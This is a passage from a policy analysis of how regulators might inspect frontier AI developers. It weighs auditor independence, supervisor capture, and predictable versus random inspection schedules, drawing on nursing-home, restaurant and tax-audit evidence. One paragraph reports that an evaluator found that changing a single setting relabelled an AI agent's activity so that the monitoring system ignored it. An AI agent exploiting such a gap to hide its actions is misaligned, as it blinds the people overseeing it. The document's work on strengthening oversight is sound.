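Supporters of private auditing reply that auditors have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud was exposed. That example also counts against relying on reputation, because the risk of collapse did not stop the firm from approving the accounts.

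If the state assigns evaluators, as AB 1 proposes, a developer can no longer threaten to take its business elsewhere. ARI proposes that, once enough accredited IVOs exist, each developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers would pay IVOs through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from any one developer and require IVOs to rotate.

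With only five developers, some of these safeguards would conflict. If the cap were 25 per cent, all examinations cost the same and IVOs had no other income, each IVO would need at least four of the five developers as clients. Two IVOs per developer makes ten examinations in each area of risk, enough work for only two IVOs. Both would examine all five developers, so the government would have nobody else to assign and no way to rotate them. A cap of 50 per cent would leave room for five IVOs, but each could depend on just two clients. ARI anticipates part of this problem by proposing to set the cap according to the size of the market.

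### Supervisors who never leave

Some supporters of universal inspection want government officials to monitor each developer continuously. ARI models its proposed oversight team on the US Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The team would examine developers' safety practices, and other federal experts would test their models. ARI argues that the government needs both, because model tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while examinations can show that the developer never ran the tests it promised.

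Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, makes the case from legal theory. Supervision here means giving officials the power to demand information and considerable discretion over how to use it. Because officials can misuse that discretion, Wills would allow supervision only if the goal is important enough to justify the risk, supervision can achieve it, and no other form of regulation can. Wills concludes that supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets these conditions, because no other approach can manage the dangers without giving up the benefits of innovation.

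The first condition is the most open to dispute. A critic could argue that annual audits, large fines and whistleblower protection would be enough. The reply is that rules written in advance go out of date quickly in AI, while an official who knows the developer can ask about dangers the rules do not mention. The Gujarat pollution study offers some support, since inspectors who used their own judgement apparently did much better than random visits would have. But those inspectors were choosing among hundreds of plants, whereas an AI supervisor might work with a single company for years.

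That closeness creates the risk of capture, in which officials come to serve the company they supervise. They may rely on its staff to explain how its systems work, or hope to work there later. ARI would therefore rotate government teams as well as IVOs, and restrict job moves between examiners and developers. But rotation means each new team has to learn the developer's systems again, and knowing those systems well was much of the reason for having permanent supervisors.

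Capture is a greater risk under universal inspection than under a lottery that sends different inspectors to a developer every few years, because inspectors and developers meet more often. But inspectors who visit rarely will miss more. A government could reduce the risk of capture by having a second team repeat some of the first team's examinations, as ARI proposes for IVOs.

### More examinations than examiners

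Even if developers pay for inspections, there may be too few experts to inspect every developer thoroughly. Suppose a regulator has one expert team, which could spend a year at one of five developers, chosen at random, or about ten weeks at each. The short visits would deter violations as well as the long one if inspectors found a fifth as many violations on each.

Inspectors would probably find more than that in ten weeks, since the most obvious problems tend to turn up first. But they might spend much of each visit getting security clearance and learning how the developer stores its records. If this took nine of the ten weeks, the regulator would do better to stay longer at fewer developers. Permanent teams avoid most of this repeated effort, though they need more staff. Universal inspection on a fixed cycle also lets developers prepare for each visit.

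ARI itself doubts that the government can examine everyone continuously as the industry grows. Its blueprint covers five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and models that act against their developers' wishes. In each area, examiners would ask whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal standards. That makes 50 examinations per cycle for five developers and 120 for twelve, not counting new areas of risk or the extra checks a developer would need as it modified its models and deployed more AI agents.

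ARI expects the government to have enough expertise but "probably" not enough capacity for the volume of work. Under its proposal, the government would gradually bring in IVOs to check whether developers follow their frameworks, but would keep judging whether the frameworks are adequate. The government would also carry out a share of the examinations in every area. ARI concedes that a healthy market of IVOs does not exist today and may never emerge.

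A regulator that visits every developer may still have to choose what to examine at each one. With twelve developers and five areas of risk, there are 60 combinations. A regulator with the staff to examine 20 of them a year could visit every developer once, choosing the area at random, and use the other eight examinations where it expected the most danger. Each area at each developer would then have at least a 1 in 5 chance of being examined that year.

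## Whether inspections should come at predictable times

A regulator that inspects every developer still has to decide when to inspect. It could set a fixed date to let developers prepare, or come at any time to keep them from relaxing. Even unannounced visits are predictable if they come at regular intervals, so a developer's incentive to comply depends on the inspection hazard, which is the chance of an inspection now given the time since the last one. The hazard is near zero for months and then high on a predictable schedule, but stays the same every week on a fully unpredictable one.

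### When announcing beats surprise

Unpredictable inspections can fail to deter neglect if a regulator can make too few of them. Suppose a developer saves $2m in every quarter that it neglects to monitor its own AI agents, and expects to pay $8m if inspectors come during such a quarter. A 25 per cent chance of a visit each quarter offsets the saving, so an average of one unpredictable visit a year deters neglect throughout the year. If the regulator can visit only once every two years, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent a quarter, and the developer neglects its monitoring throughout. The regulator would do better to announce four of the eight quarters in advance and have a 25 per cent chance of visiting in each. The developer would then monitor its agents in those four quarters, and the regulator could choose the quarters with the largest planned training runs.

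In a 2006 model by the economist Edward Lazear, announcing what inspectors will check is better when checks are too scarce, or penalties too small, to deter violations everywhere. Otherwise secrecy is better. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, add that in this model, spreading checks evenly and at random across a chosen set of periods secures good behaviour in those periods with the fewest checks. But a check in Lazear's model reveals only what someone is doing at that moment, as a speed gun does, whereas an inspector at an AI developer can also look through logs of past activity.

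Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) modelled inspections that cover the past conduct of a firm with a reputation to protect. In Ball and Knoepfle's summary, the cheapest way to keep the firm behaving well is to keep the chance of an inspection the same at every moment. A regulator that also values the information from each inspection has a reason to visit at more regular intervals, because random timing leaves some long gaps in which its knowledge goes out of date.

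### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

In Ball and Knoepfle's own model, a project ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The person running it can work or shirk. Working makes a breakthrough come sooner and a breakdown later. Whoever is paying for the project can buy inspections, and will close the project if one reveals shirking. Ball and Knoepfle looked for the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the person working throughout.

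Whether inspections should come at predictable times depends on who is likely to still be running a project when the inspection date arrives. Suppose a diligent research team has a 1 in 2 chance of finishing its project each year, and an idle team never finishes. If the funder fixes an inspection for the end of year two, an idle team is certain to face it. A diligent team has a 1/4 chance of still being at work, so the funder expects to pay for 0.25 inspections of a diligent team. If the funder instead tosses a coin to choose between year one and year three, the average wait is the same and an idle team is still certain to be inspected, but the expected number of inspections of a diligent team rises to (1/2 + 1/8)/2, or about 0.31, so the fixed date costs the funder less for the same threat.

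In the example of a dangerous plant, by contrast, a random inspection date is a bigger threat to a careless operator than a fixed one. A careful operator never has an accident, while a careless one has a 1 in 2 chance each year of an accident that closes the plant. The regulator pays for one inspection of a careful operator under either schedule. An inspection fixed at the end of year two finds a careless operator still running with probability 0.25. If a coin toss decides between the end of year one and the end of year three, the probability is 0.31.

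Under the coin toss, however, an operator that isn't visited in year one knows it is safe for the next two years. A constant 1 in 2 chance of a visit each year removes this safe period, keeps the average wait at two years and raises the probability of reaching a careless operator to 1/3.

Ball and Knoepfle prove that if inspections always reveal past shirking, a fixed cycle is best when work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random timing, with an inspection equally likely at every moment, is best when work mainly prevents breakdowns. If work does both equally, the two schedules cost the same. In their breakdown example, their formulas imply that the best random schedule costs 24 per cent less than the best fixed one.

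Imperfect inspections complicate the result for breakdowns. In the model, shirking leaves evidence only after a while, so someone who has just passed an inspection would probably pass another a week later, which makes the second visit largely useless. The best schedule therefore starts with a period without inspections. As soon as it ends, inspectors come with some fixed probability. If they don't, the chance of a visit on any given day stays the same until one happens, and then the cycle starts again. If evidence builds up slowly enough, the best schedule is to inspect at fixed intervals.

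In another of Ball and Knoepfle's examples, the best schedule depends heavily on how quickly shirking leaves evidence. If the unit of time is a year, a month of shirking has a 34 per cent chance of leaving evidence. The formulas then give about four months without visits, a two-thirds chance of a visit as soon as that period ends and, if none comes then, an average wait of five more months. If the chance of a month's shirking leaving evidence were between about 10 and 26 per cent, a fixed cycle would be best. Below about 10 per cent, no schedule would keep the person working.

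All this assumes that evidence lasts. Ball and Knoepfle also consider people who can repair their record by working hard just before an inspection, as students do when they cram for an exam. If such repairs are fast enough relative to how quickly evidence builds up, the best schedule keeps the chance of inspection constant at every moment, with no quiet period.

### Nursing homes between inspections

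Researchers can rarely see what firms do when no inspector is present. American nursing homes are an exception, because they file daily payroll records and the government records their patients' deaths. Federal rules require an unannounced inspection of each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74 per cent of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance that a home would be inspected in a given week, if it had not been already, was close to zero for the first 35 weeks and then rose steeply. The chance of inspection also varied with the time since the last visit in the other systems they examined, which cover mines, public housing, New York restaurants, and makers of drugs, food and tobacco.

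Gandhi and colleagues measured effort by combining staffing hours with data on how often homes restrained patients or gave them antipsychotic drugs. Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might return to check on repairs. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4 per cent lower mortality.

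The pattern does not seem to come from homes admitting healthier patients at certain times. The researchers predicted each patient's survival from their condition before admission, and the predictions hardly changed over the cycle. Effort also rose faster in states where inspections came closer together, which suggests that homes were responding to the risk of a visit.

Each increase in the hazard raised effort by less than the one before. The response was therefore concave, which makes a steady risk more effective than a concentrated one. For example, suppose the hours a firm spends on safety each quarter equal ten times the square root of the percentage chance of a visit. The table compares three schedules that all average one visit a year.

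| Schedule | Chance of a visit in each quarter (per cent) | Hours of safety work in each quarter | Hours in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 200 |
| Partly predictable | 0, 0, 36, 64 | 0, 0, 60, 80 | 140 |
| Fixed date | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 100 |

If the firm instead worked two hours for every percentage point of risk, all three schedules would produce 200 hours. If it did nothing until the risk reached 30 per cent, the steady schedule would produce no work, and in that case Lazear would announce the visit.

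Gandhi and colleagues used their data to model how homes choose their effort, and then simulated other schedules. They estimate that the threat of inspection now saves 886 lives a year compared with having no inspections. With the same number of inspections, keeping the chance of inspection constant, however long ago the last one was, would save another 92, or 10 per cent more. In a November 2025 version of the paper, they estimated this gain at 12 per cent. To save as many extra lives on the present schedule, the government would have to carry out about 10 per cent more inspections.

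An AI regulator might start from a published calendar, so a more useful comparison for it is between inspections on fixed dates and inspections at a constant hazard. In the simulations, fixed dates save 771 lives a year and a constant hazard saves 978, or 27 per cent more.

With unpredictable timing, the government would know only 2.7 per cent less about the quality of homes in an average week, because some homes would go much longer without a visit. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that the government would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to be indifferent between the two schedules. Moving to fixed dates would give it almost no extra information, because homes change so fast that inspection results are out of date by the middle of a normal cycle.

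These gains come from a simulation, and no regulator has tested them by switching nursing homes to a constant hazard. Homes also had an unusually strong reason to delay effort because, in the model's estimates, each week's effort affected inspection results only a quarter as much as the following week's. Where records preserve evidence of neglect for longer, firms gain less from waiting, and surprise is probably less useful.

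Nursing homes also respond strongly once inspectors arrive, but nearly all of the responses disappear as soon as the inspection ends, according to *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025). Patients admitted to higher-rated homes were still less likely to die, so an inspection can rank firms correctly even if it makes every firm look better than it is. A ranking helps a family choose between homes, but an AI regulator needs to know whether each developer is safe enough, and even the best of twelve developers might not be.

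### Published calendars and forewarned kitchens

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a site's monitor was retired.

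The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was over 7 per cent in counties close to the legal limit, and almost zero in counties whose recent readings were good. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since on monitored days they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. An AI developer close to breaking a rule would likewise have the most reason to study an inspection calendar, so a small average effect across developers would not be very reassuring.

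The EPA had financial reasons for its calendar. Zou explains that a random schedule would have brought administrative costs, and that the agency estimated in 1993 that measuring every day costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day.

Restaurants can prepare for an inspection with much less than a year's warning. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 1,913 food businesses in Los Angeles County that share a site with others, such as stalls in a food court. On some days inspectors visited only one business at a site, and on others they visited several, which let most of those businesses know an inspection was coming. At the same business, inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations, and 16.3 per cent more of the most serious kind, when they visited no others at the site than when they also visited its neighbours.

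The Los Angeles records do not show which business inspectors visited first, so the figures for forewarned businesses include some that were surprised. Records from Las Vegas do show the order, because they include starting times. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) found that restaurants there received 21 per cent more penalty points when they were inspected first than when inspectors had started elsewhere in the building. Inspectors also cited them for 31 per cent more critical violations, the ones most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference came mainly from violations that staff can fix quickly.

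During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona inspected kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video, at prearranged times. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, reports that inspectors recorded 41 per cent fewer violations this way. The kitchens had probably prepared, because the fall was 53 per cent for five violations that inspectors detect with the same tests in both formats, which a camera would be unlikely to miss. When inspectors next came in person, they found 28 per cent more violations than before the pandemic rules. Appointments seem to have made violations easier to hide and weakened the incentive to prevent them.

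### The Danish hospital trial

The main evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in Denmark. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. To keep the assignment secret, they gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let it assume the inspection would take place just before. Inspectors arrived at the hospitals in the unannounced group about three months early.

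The inspectors judged each hospital on 113 measures of organisation, patient care and safety. Hospitals in the unannounced group met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 2.5 points less often to 1.3 points more often. Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 5 points, and they concluded that surprise inspections were no better at finding problems than announced ones.

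The hospitals had little reason to prepare, though, because the researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation, its official certificate of quality. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who knew the date could have decided not to prepare.

The trial also could not rule out an effect as large as the one in Las Vegas. Hospitals failed to meet the standards only about 4 per cent of the time. If surprise had led inspectors to find 31 per cent more failures, the difference between the groups would have been about 1.1 percentage points, which is within the trial's range. The result is weak evidence against surprise inspections, and it fits the pattern in the other studies, where firms took advantage of advance notice when a bad result would hurt them and they could improve it quickly.

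### Surprise visits to AI developers

None of these studies involved AI developers, so applying them to AI requires inference. Preventing a catastrophe is a breakdown task in Ball and Knoepfle's sense, which favours unpredictable inspections. AI inspections are also imprecise, which favours a gap between visits. Together, these results suggest a period without inspections after each visit, then random inspections at a constant hazard rate.

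The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. In the model, random timing saves money because careless people tend to have a breakdown before a distant inspection can reach them. This effect is small if catastrophes are rare even at careless developers. Suppose that neglect adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and that the regulator and the developer both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. With the same relative payoffs as in the example where random timing cost 24 per cent less, the saving under Ball and Knoepfle's formulas would be only 5 per cent. For imperfect inspections, the quiet period would lengthen from about four months to about fifteen.

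The argument for a quiet period is weaker if inspectors can miss evidence that already exists. In the model, inspectors fail only because shirking has not yet left any evidence, so returning quickly is useless. Inspectors at an AI developer may more often fail because the evidence is in a record they did not open. In the earlier example of an auditor who checks 8 of 20 controls, a second visit with a new random draw would raise the chance of finding a given deficiency from 0.32 to 0.54, even if it came the following week.

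A better reason for surprise inspections is that they leave developers less time for window-dressing. A developer that expected inspectors next week could switch on a neglected monitoring system, restrict what its AI agents may do, finish overdue paperwork and tell staff what to say. It could not carry out six months of missed safety tests or undo a training run. It could alter old logs, but that would be a further offence and could leave traces. Surprise should therefore help most in checking current practices that a developer can change within days, and least in checking records of past decisions.

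Surprise also does little to uncover flaws that the developer does not know about, because the developer cannot hide them even with advance notice. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its internal AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic had agreed to the visit, and the researcher still found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring system ignored it.

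### What notice is worth

A developer may be unable to admit inspectors who arrive unannounced. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a developer may need time to vet the inspectors, prepare secure laptops, arrange supervision and make staff available for interviews. It might even have to pause or change a large training run. If the scheme is voluntary, developers may refuse surprise visits, and a regulator would then learn less than from scheduled visits.

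The Las Vegas figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that giving notice would save money only if it made each inspection at least 24 per cent cheaper. If surprised restaurants have 31 per cent more critical violations, inspectors who give notice find only about 76 per cent as many as those who don't. In the example of twelve developers, notice would reduce the detection probability from 0.8 to about 0.61, and the regulator would need about four inspections a year, instead of three, to deter violations. With the 41 per cent drop from Maricopa County, the regulator would need about five inspections, and each would have to be at least 41 per cent cheaper.

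Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI developers. It is probably lower than in restaurants for an audit of old records, but it could be higher for a check on whether staff review the alerts from their monitoring systems.

A regulator can reduce the need for notice by completing the slowest preparations in advance. At the start of each year, it could vet a pool of inspectors, set up their devices and agree on the terms of access, and then send inspectors at any time. The developer would still have to find staff and supervisors at short notice.

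Australia has adopted another compromise, and since July 2023 its hospitals have had to accept accreditation visits at short notice, such as 48 hours. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists tactics that hospitals can use when they know the date of a visit. Managers can put their most compliant staff on duty, distract or befriend the assessors, or arrange the timetable so that the assessors miss problems. Two days is enough for some of these tactics but not for a long clean-up. Scanlan and colleagues found little evidence on whether short notice works, and their own study of two Queensland hospitals is still under way.

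Notice of 48 hours would give AI developers time to find the right engineers and also to coach them. Requiring developers to preserve all logs and internal messages from the moment they receive notice would make a last-minute clean-up riskier, because inspectors could see what had changed.

Some inspections should be predictable because their findings are most useful at a particular time. An inspection shortly before a developer starts using a much more capable model can influence the decision to use it, while one at a random date might come a month too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that reviews could also follow serious incidents or changes to what AI agents may do inside the company. Evaluators would depend on the developer to tell them about many of these events, and they could disagree with the developer about whether an event was serious enough for a review. The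 paper's preferred solution is for evaluators to stay permanently, so that nobody has to choose a date. Until that is feasible, it recommends regular reviews, with extra ones after important changes.

### Adding surprise to a yearly cycle

The annual audits and six-monthly reports in current AI laws and bills follow a schedule that developers can learn. The simplest remedy is to draw the month of each year's visit by lot, but then a developer knows it is safe for the rest of the year once inspectors have visited. If they come in February, it has no need to worry about another visit until the new year. On average, a developer would know it was safe for five and a half months out of twelve.

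If each developer had a 1 in 12 chance of a visit every month, it would average one visit a year but could never count on a period without one. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes how a computer can build such a timetable for a team of five inspectors. The computer rejects any plan in which the gaps between visits to a site differ too much from the pattern that a constant chance of a visit would produce. A regulator that makes only a handful of visits a year would have too few gaps to test, but it could draw lots each month. But each developer would have a 35 per cent chance of going a year without a visit, and missing a year would break any law that requires an annual inspection.

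The regulator could instead keep the annual visit on a known date and add a few surprise visits. In the square-root example, a visit certain to come in the fourth quarter produces 100 hours of safety work, all in that quarter. A 4 per cent chance of an extra visit in each of the other three quarters would add 20 hours in each, raising the total to 160. For twelve developers, this would take an average of between one and two extra visits a year.

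The square-root rule probably exaggerates the benefit, because under it, firms respond very strongly to the first few percentage points of risk. If they responded in proportion to the risk, at two hours per percentage point, the extra visits would add 24 hours of work rather than 60. Those hours would still fall in months when a developer would otherwise have felt safe, as long as it did not misjudge its odds of another visit after the annual one.

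## How regulated firms respond to a partly random scheme

Most inspection lotteries are only partly random. Fixed rules determine which firms enter the draw, when a visited firm can be drawn again and how a risk score changes its odds. Firms can learn these rules and plan around them, even if the draw itself is honest.

### Safe after its turn

Suppose a regulator inspects one of five developers each year and draws without replacement. The chance of inspection for a developer not yet inspected rises from 1 in 5 in the first year to 1 in 4, 1 in 3, 1 in 2 and then to certainty in the fifth. A developer that has been inspected cannot be inspected again until the next round. On average, two of the five developers know each year that they will not be inspected. If the regulator draws with replacement, each developer has a 1 in 5 chance every year.

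Which method deters more violations depends on how much developers gain by violating. Suppose a violator expects to pay $8m if inspected, so a 1 in 5 chance of inspection offsets a gain of $1.6m. If each developer would gain $1.5m a year by violating, drawing with replacement deters all five every year. Drawing without replacement deters only those not yet inspected in the current round, so developers violate in 10 of the 25 firm-years in each round. If the gain is $2m, a 1 in 5 chance is too low, and drawing with replacement deters nobody. Drawing without replacement still deters the developers not yet inspected from the second year onwards, so developers comply in 10 of the 25 firm-years. A regulator with too few inspectors may therefore do better to exclude developers it has already inspected and concentrate on the rest.

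If inspectors read old logs, a developer that breaks the rules just after an inspection may still be caught at the next one. But the next inspection could be nine years away, so the regulator would have to make developers keep their logs for at least that long.

Drawing with replacement removes the safe period after an inspection but can leave some developers unvisited for years. The regulator could limit these gaps by promising to visit any developer that had gone five years without an inspection, although the developer could predict that visit.

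Developers may also ask for a guaranteed gap between inspections, because inspections take up their engineers' time. If a developer is inspected once a year on average, a guaranteed gap of three months means it faces no risk of inspection for a quarter of the time, and a gap of six months means it faces none for half. Some gap may be worthwhile if neglect takes months to leave evidence, as in Ball and Knoepfle's model. Otherwise, the regulator could keep the risk constant and make any inspection that soon follows another much shorter.

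### Misjudging the odds after a visit

Even if a visit leaves the odds of another unchanged, people may believe it has lowered them. In laboratory experiments on tax evasion, participants often comply much less just after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after First World War soldiers who are said to have sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to hit the same place. The name comes from work by the economist Luigi Mittone, including *Dynamic Behaviour in Tax Evasion* (2006), which reports eight experiments.

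In *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009) asked 120 Italian business students to file 60 imaginary tax returns each, and told them the chance of an audit was 15 per cent. In the group with randomly spaced audits, participants who had just been audited and found honest paid less tax in the next round 53 per cent of the time. They had no fine to recover, so they had probably misjudged the chance of another audit. The drop disappeared in groups whose audits began with three in a row. Another group, which was audited every second round at first, saw the pattern and paid 17 per cent less in tax and fines than the rest. However, average tax payments, excluding fines, did not differ significantly between the groups, so the spacing of audits mainly affected when people evaded.

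*Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) reports a later experiment in which participants were reminded of the true odds of an audit in every round. They still lowered their estimate of the odds by 4.3 percentage points after an audit, and their compliance fell by 13.2 points. Among participants who did not know the odds, compliance fell by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Compliance rose by 19.2 points when the audits went to whoever had reported the least income, because audited participants then learned that others were reporting more.

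Part of the drop comes from how researchers measure it. A participant who was fully honest in the audited round can only comply as much or less in the next one. When Kasper and Rablen removed these cases, along with those of complete evaders, who can only comply as much or more, the 13.2-point fall became a 7.3-point rise. Kasper and Alm found no bomb crater effect when they compared audited participants with unaudited ones, whose compliance also varied a lot from round to round.

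Audits seem to make individual taxpayers more compliant. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) studied a British programme that selected more than 53,000 tax returns at random. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. The increase was worth £1,230 per taxpayer, about 1.5 times what the audits recovered. Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their behaviour.

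Advani and colleagues think audits raise the income people later report because the authority learns what they really earn and can more easily spot underreporting. The increase lasted longest for pensions, which hardly change from year to year, and had almost vanished for self-employment income three years after its peak. Inspecting an AI developer would probably be more like auditing a self-employed person, because what inspectors learn about one model may reveal little about how the developer tests the next.

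Companies may also respond differently from individuals. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) found that American corporations gradually became more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. This pattern fits firms that adjust to how likely they think another audit is. It is probably a better guide to AI developers than the behaviour of students or individual taxpayers, although aggressive tax planning is often legal. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found that random audits had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers than on others.

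A regulator that draws with replacement can correct firms' misjudged odds of inspection by letting them see that repeat visits happen. If it draws one of five developers each year, there is a 59 per cent chance that some developer is picked two years in a row within the first five years. The drawback is that the regulator uses an inspection on a developer it has only just examined.

The regulator could instead raise the fine for violations that follow an inspection, as Alm, Cox and Sadiraj (2019) recommend on the basis of a tax experiment in Colombia. Suppose a developer's true chance of inspection is 0.25, but after a visit it thinks the chance has fallen by 4.3 percentage points, as Kasper and Rablen's participants did. To deter it from a violation that would gain it $2m and that inspectors find 80 per cent of the time, the regulator would have to raise the penalty from $10m to about $12m.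 But two developers could then pay different fines for the same violation only because inspectors had recently visited one of them. That would be hard to justify if the earlier visit had found nothing wrong.

### Staying below the line

A firm can also avoid an inspection lottery by staying out of the pool. Spain has a special tax unit for companies that report more than €6m in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the tax authority, but tax rates are the same above and below that threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that companies bunched just below €6m, especially in industries whose sales leave a paper trail.

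In an earlier version of the study, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) estimated that companies that moved below the line reported €276,000 to €520,000 less revenue than they otherwise would have, a cut of 5 to 9 per cent. At least part of this cut seems to have been false reporting, because companies just below the line reported high spending on materials and low spending on wages relative to their revenue. If they had simply produced less, both figures should have been low.

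Firms do not bunch below every threshold. In *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025) studied American corporations with assets near $10m, the line at which the IRS's division for large businesses takes over. The IRS moved the line there in 2002, but corporations did not start bunching until 2004, when the gap in audit rates between corporations just above and just below the line grew from 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points. Corporations near the line then reported about 5 per cent less in assets. A new disclosure form took effect at the same line in 2004, but it probably wasn't the cause, because another type of corporation had to file the form from 2006 and did not bunch.

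Nobody seems to have measured bunching among AI developers, but the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act could encourage it. A company that planned a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could get below the bill's computing threshold by cutting the run by 5 per cent, which would hardly weaken the model. Companies that are catching up with the leading developers are more likely to do this than the leaders, who would have to give up their most capable models to stay below the threshold.

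The spending thresholds could affect larger companies. A developer that had spent $10.4bn on AI development over three years would have to cut $400m to leave the bill's top tier, far more than it would save in audit fees. But it could save the fees at almost no cost by relabelling $400m of that spending as general computing, if the law's definitions allowed it. Spanish companies' suspicious accounts suggest that a regulator should worry about such relabelling at least as much as about developers that actually cut their spending.

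In an article for the University of Warwick, Almunia proposes replacing Spain's threshold with enforcement that increases with a firm's size and complexity. A weighted lottery can do this. Suppose a developer's chance of inspection rises by 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power it uses. Cutting its computing power by 2 per cent then lowers its chance by less than 0.2 points. If the chance instead jumped from zero to 25 per cent at a threshold, the same cut could lower it by 25 points.

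The sliding scale would require the regulator to collect reliable figures from many smaller companies. It suits inspections better than duties such as hiring an auditor, which either apply to a company or don't. If the law needs a sharp line, the regulator could occasionally inspect a developer just below it to check that its figures are true.

### Scores that firms can change

A risk score gives firms more to manipulate than a single threshold does, because it usually combines several measures. Strategic classification is the study of how people get a better result from a scoring rule by changing the things it measures. These changes may be real improvements or only cosmetic.

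Tax research shows that firms can move their misreporting to whatever the authorities check least. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite a study from Ecuador in which firms that could no longer hide revenue claimed higher costs instead. They also cite one in which small American businesses did the same after card companies began reporting their sales, leaving their taxable income almost unchanged. An AI developer scored on the number of incidents it reports could similarly record some as routine faults. The American employers in OSHA's injury survey apparently did not adjust their reports, but they faced random checks and large fines.

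Adding chance to the rule can make this kind of gaming unprofitable. Suppose a regulator scores developers from 0 to 100 and inspects every one that scores above 70. An inspection costs a developer $4m in disruption and expected penalties, but the developer can lower its score with cosmetic paperwork for $0.2m per point. A developer that scores 80 can spend $2m to get down to 70 and avoid a $4m inspection. Gaming is profitable for any developer that scores between 70 and 90.

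Now suppose the regulator uses a lottery in which the chance of inspection rises steadily from 0.1 at a score of 50 to 0.9 at a score of 90. Each point then changes the chance by 0.02, which is worth $0.08m to the developer. The paperwork costs $0.2m per point, so it no longer saves the developer money.

The lottery works only if it spreads the rise in inspection risk over enough points, which in this example means more than 16. If paperwork cost only $0.05m per point, the rise would have to cover more than 64 points, and the lottery would be close to a uniform draw for most developers. The regulator would then do better to find a measure that is harder to fake, or to check the developer's figures.

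Chance also makes the targeting less accurate. A developer that scores 85 now has a 20 per cent chance of escaping inspection, and one that scores 55 has the same chance of being inspected. More seriously, the lottery also weakens the reward for real improvements. If honest safety work also costs $0.2m per point, a developer that would have done it to get below 70 no longer has that reason to do it. Randomness therefore helps most when faking a lower score is cheaper than earning one, and when the regulator has other ways to reward safety.

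### What firms infer from missing visits

A firm that has gone several years without an inspection may conclude that the regulator lacks the staff to carry out its plans. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can function properly. A constrained inspector audits rarely, whatever its intentions, while a functioning one audits more often and can raise its audit rate further by making an effort. With each period that passes without an audit, the firm therefore thinks it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

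For example, suppose a developer initially believes there is an 80 per cent chance that its regulator is well staffed and visits with probability 0.4 each year, and a 20 per cent chance that it is short of inspectors and visits with probability 0.1. The developer is deterred only if it expects at least a 0.25 chance of a visit. The table shows how its beliefs change if no inspector comes. The last column is for a regulator with a protected minimum budget, whose yearly chance of visiting is 0.36 if well staffed and 0.26 if short of inspectors.

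| Years without a visit | Believed chance that the regulator is short of inspectors (per cent) | Expected chance of a visit next year | Expected chance with a protected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

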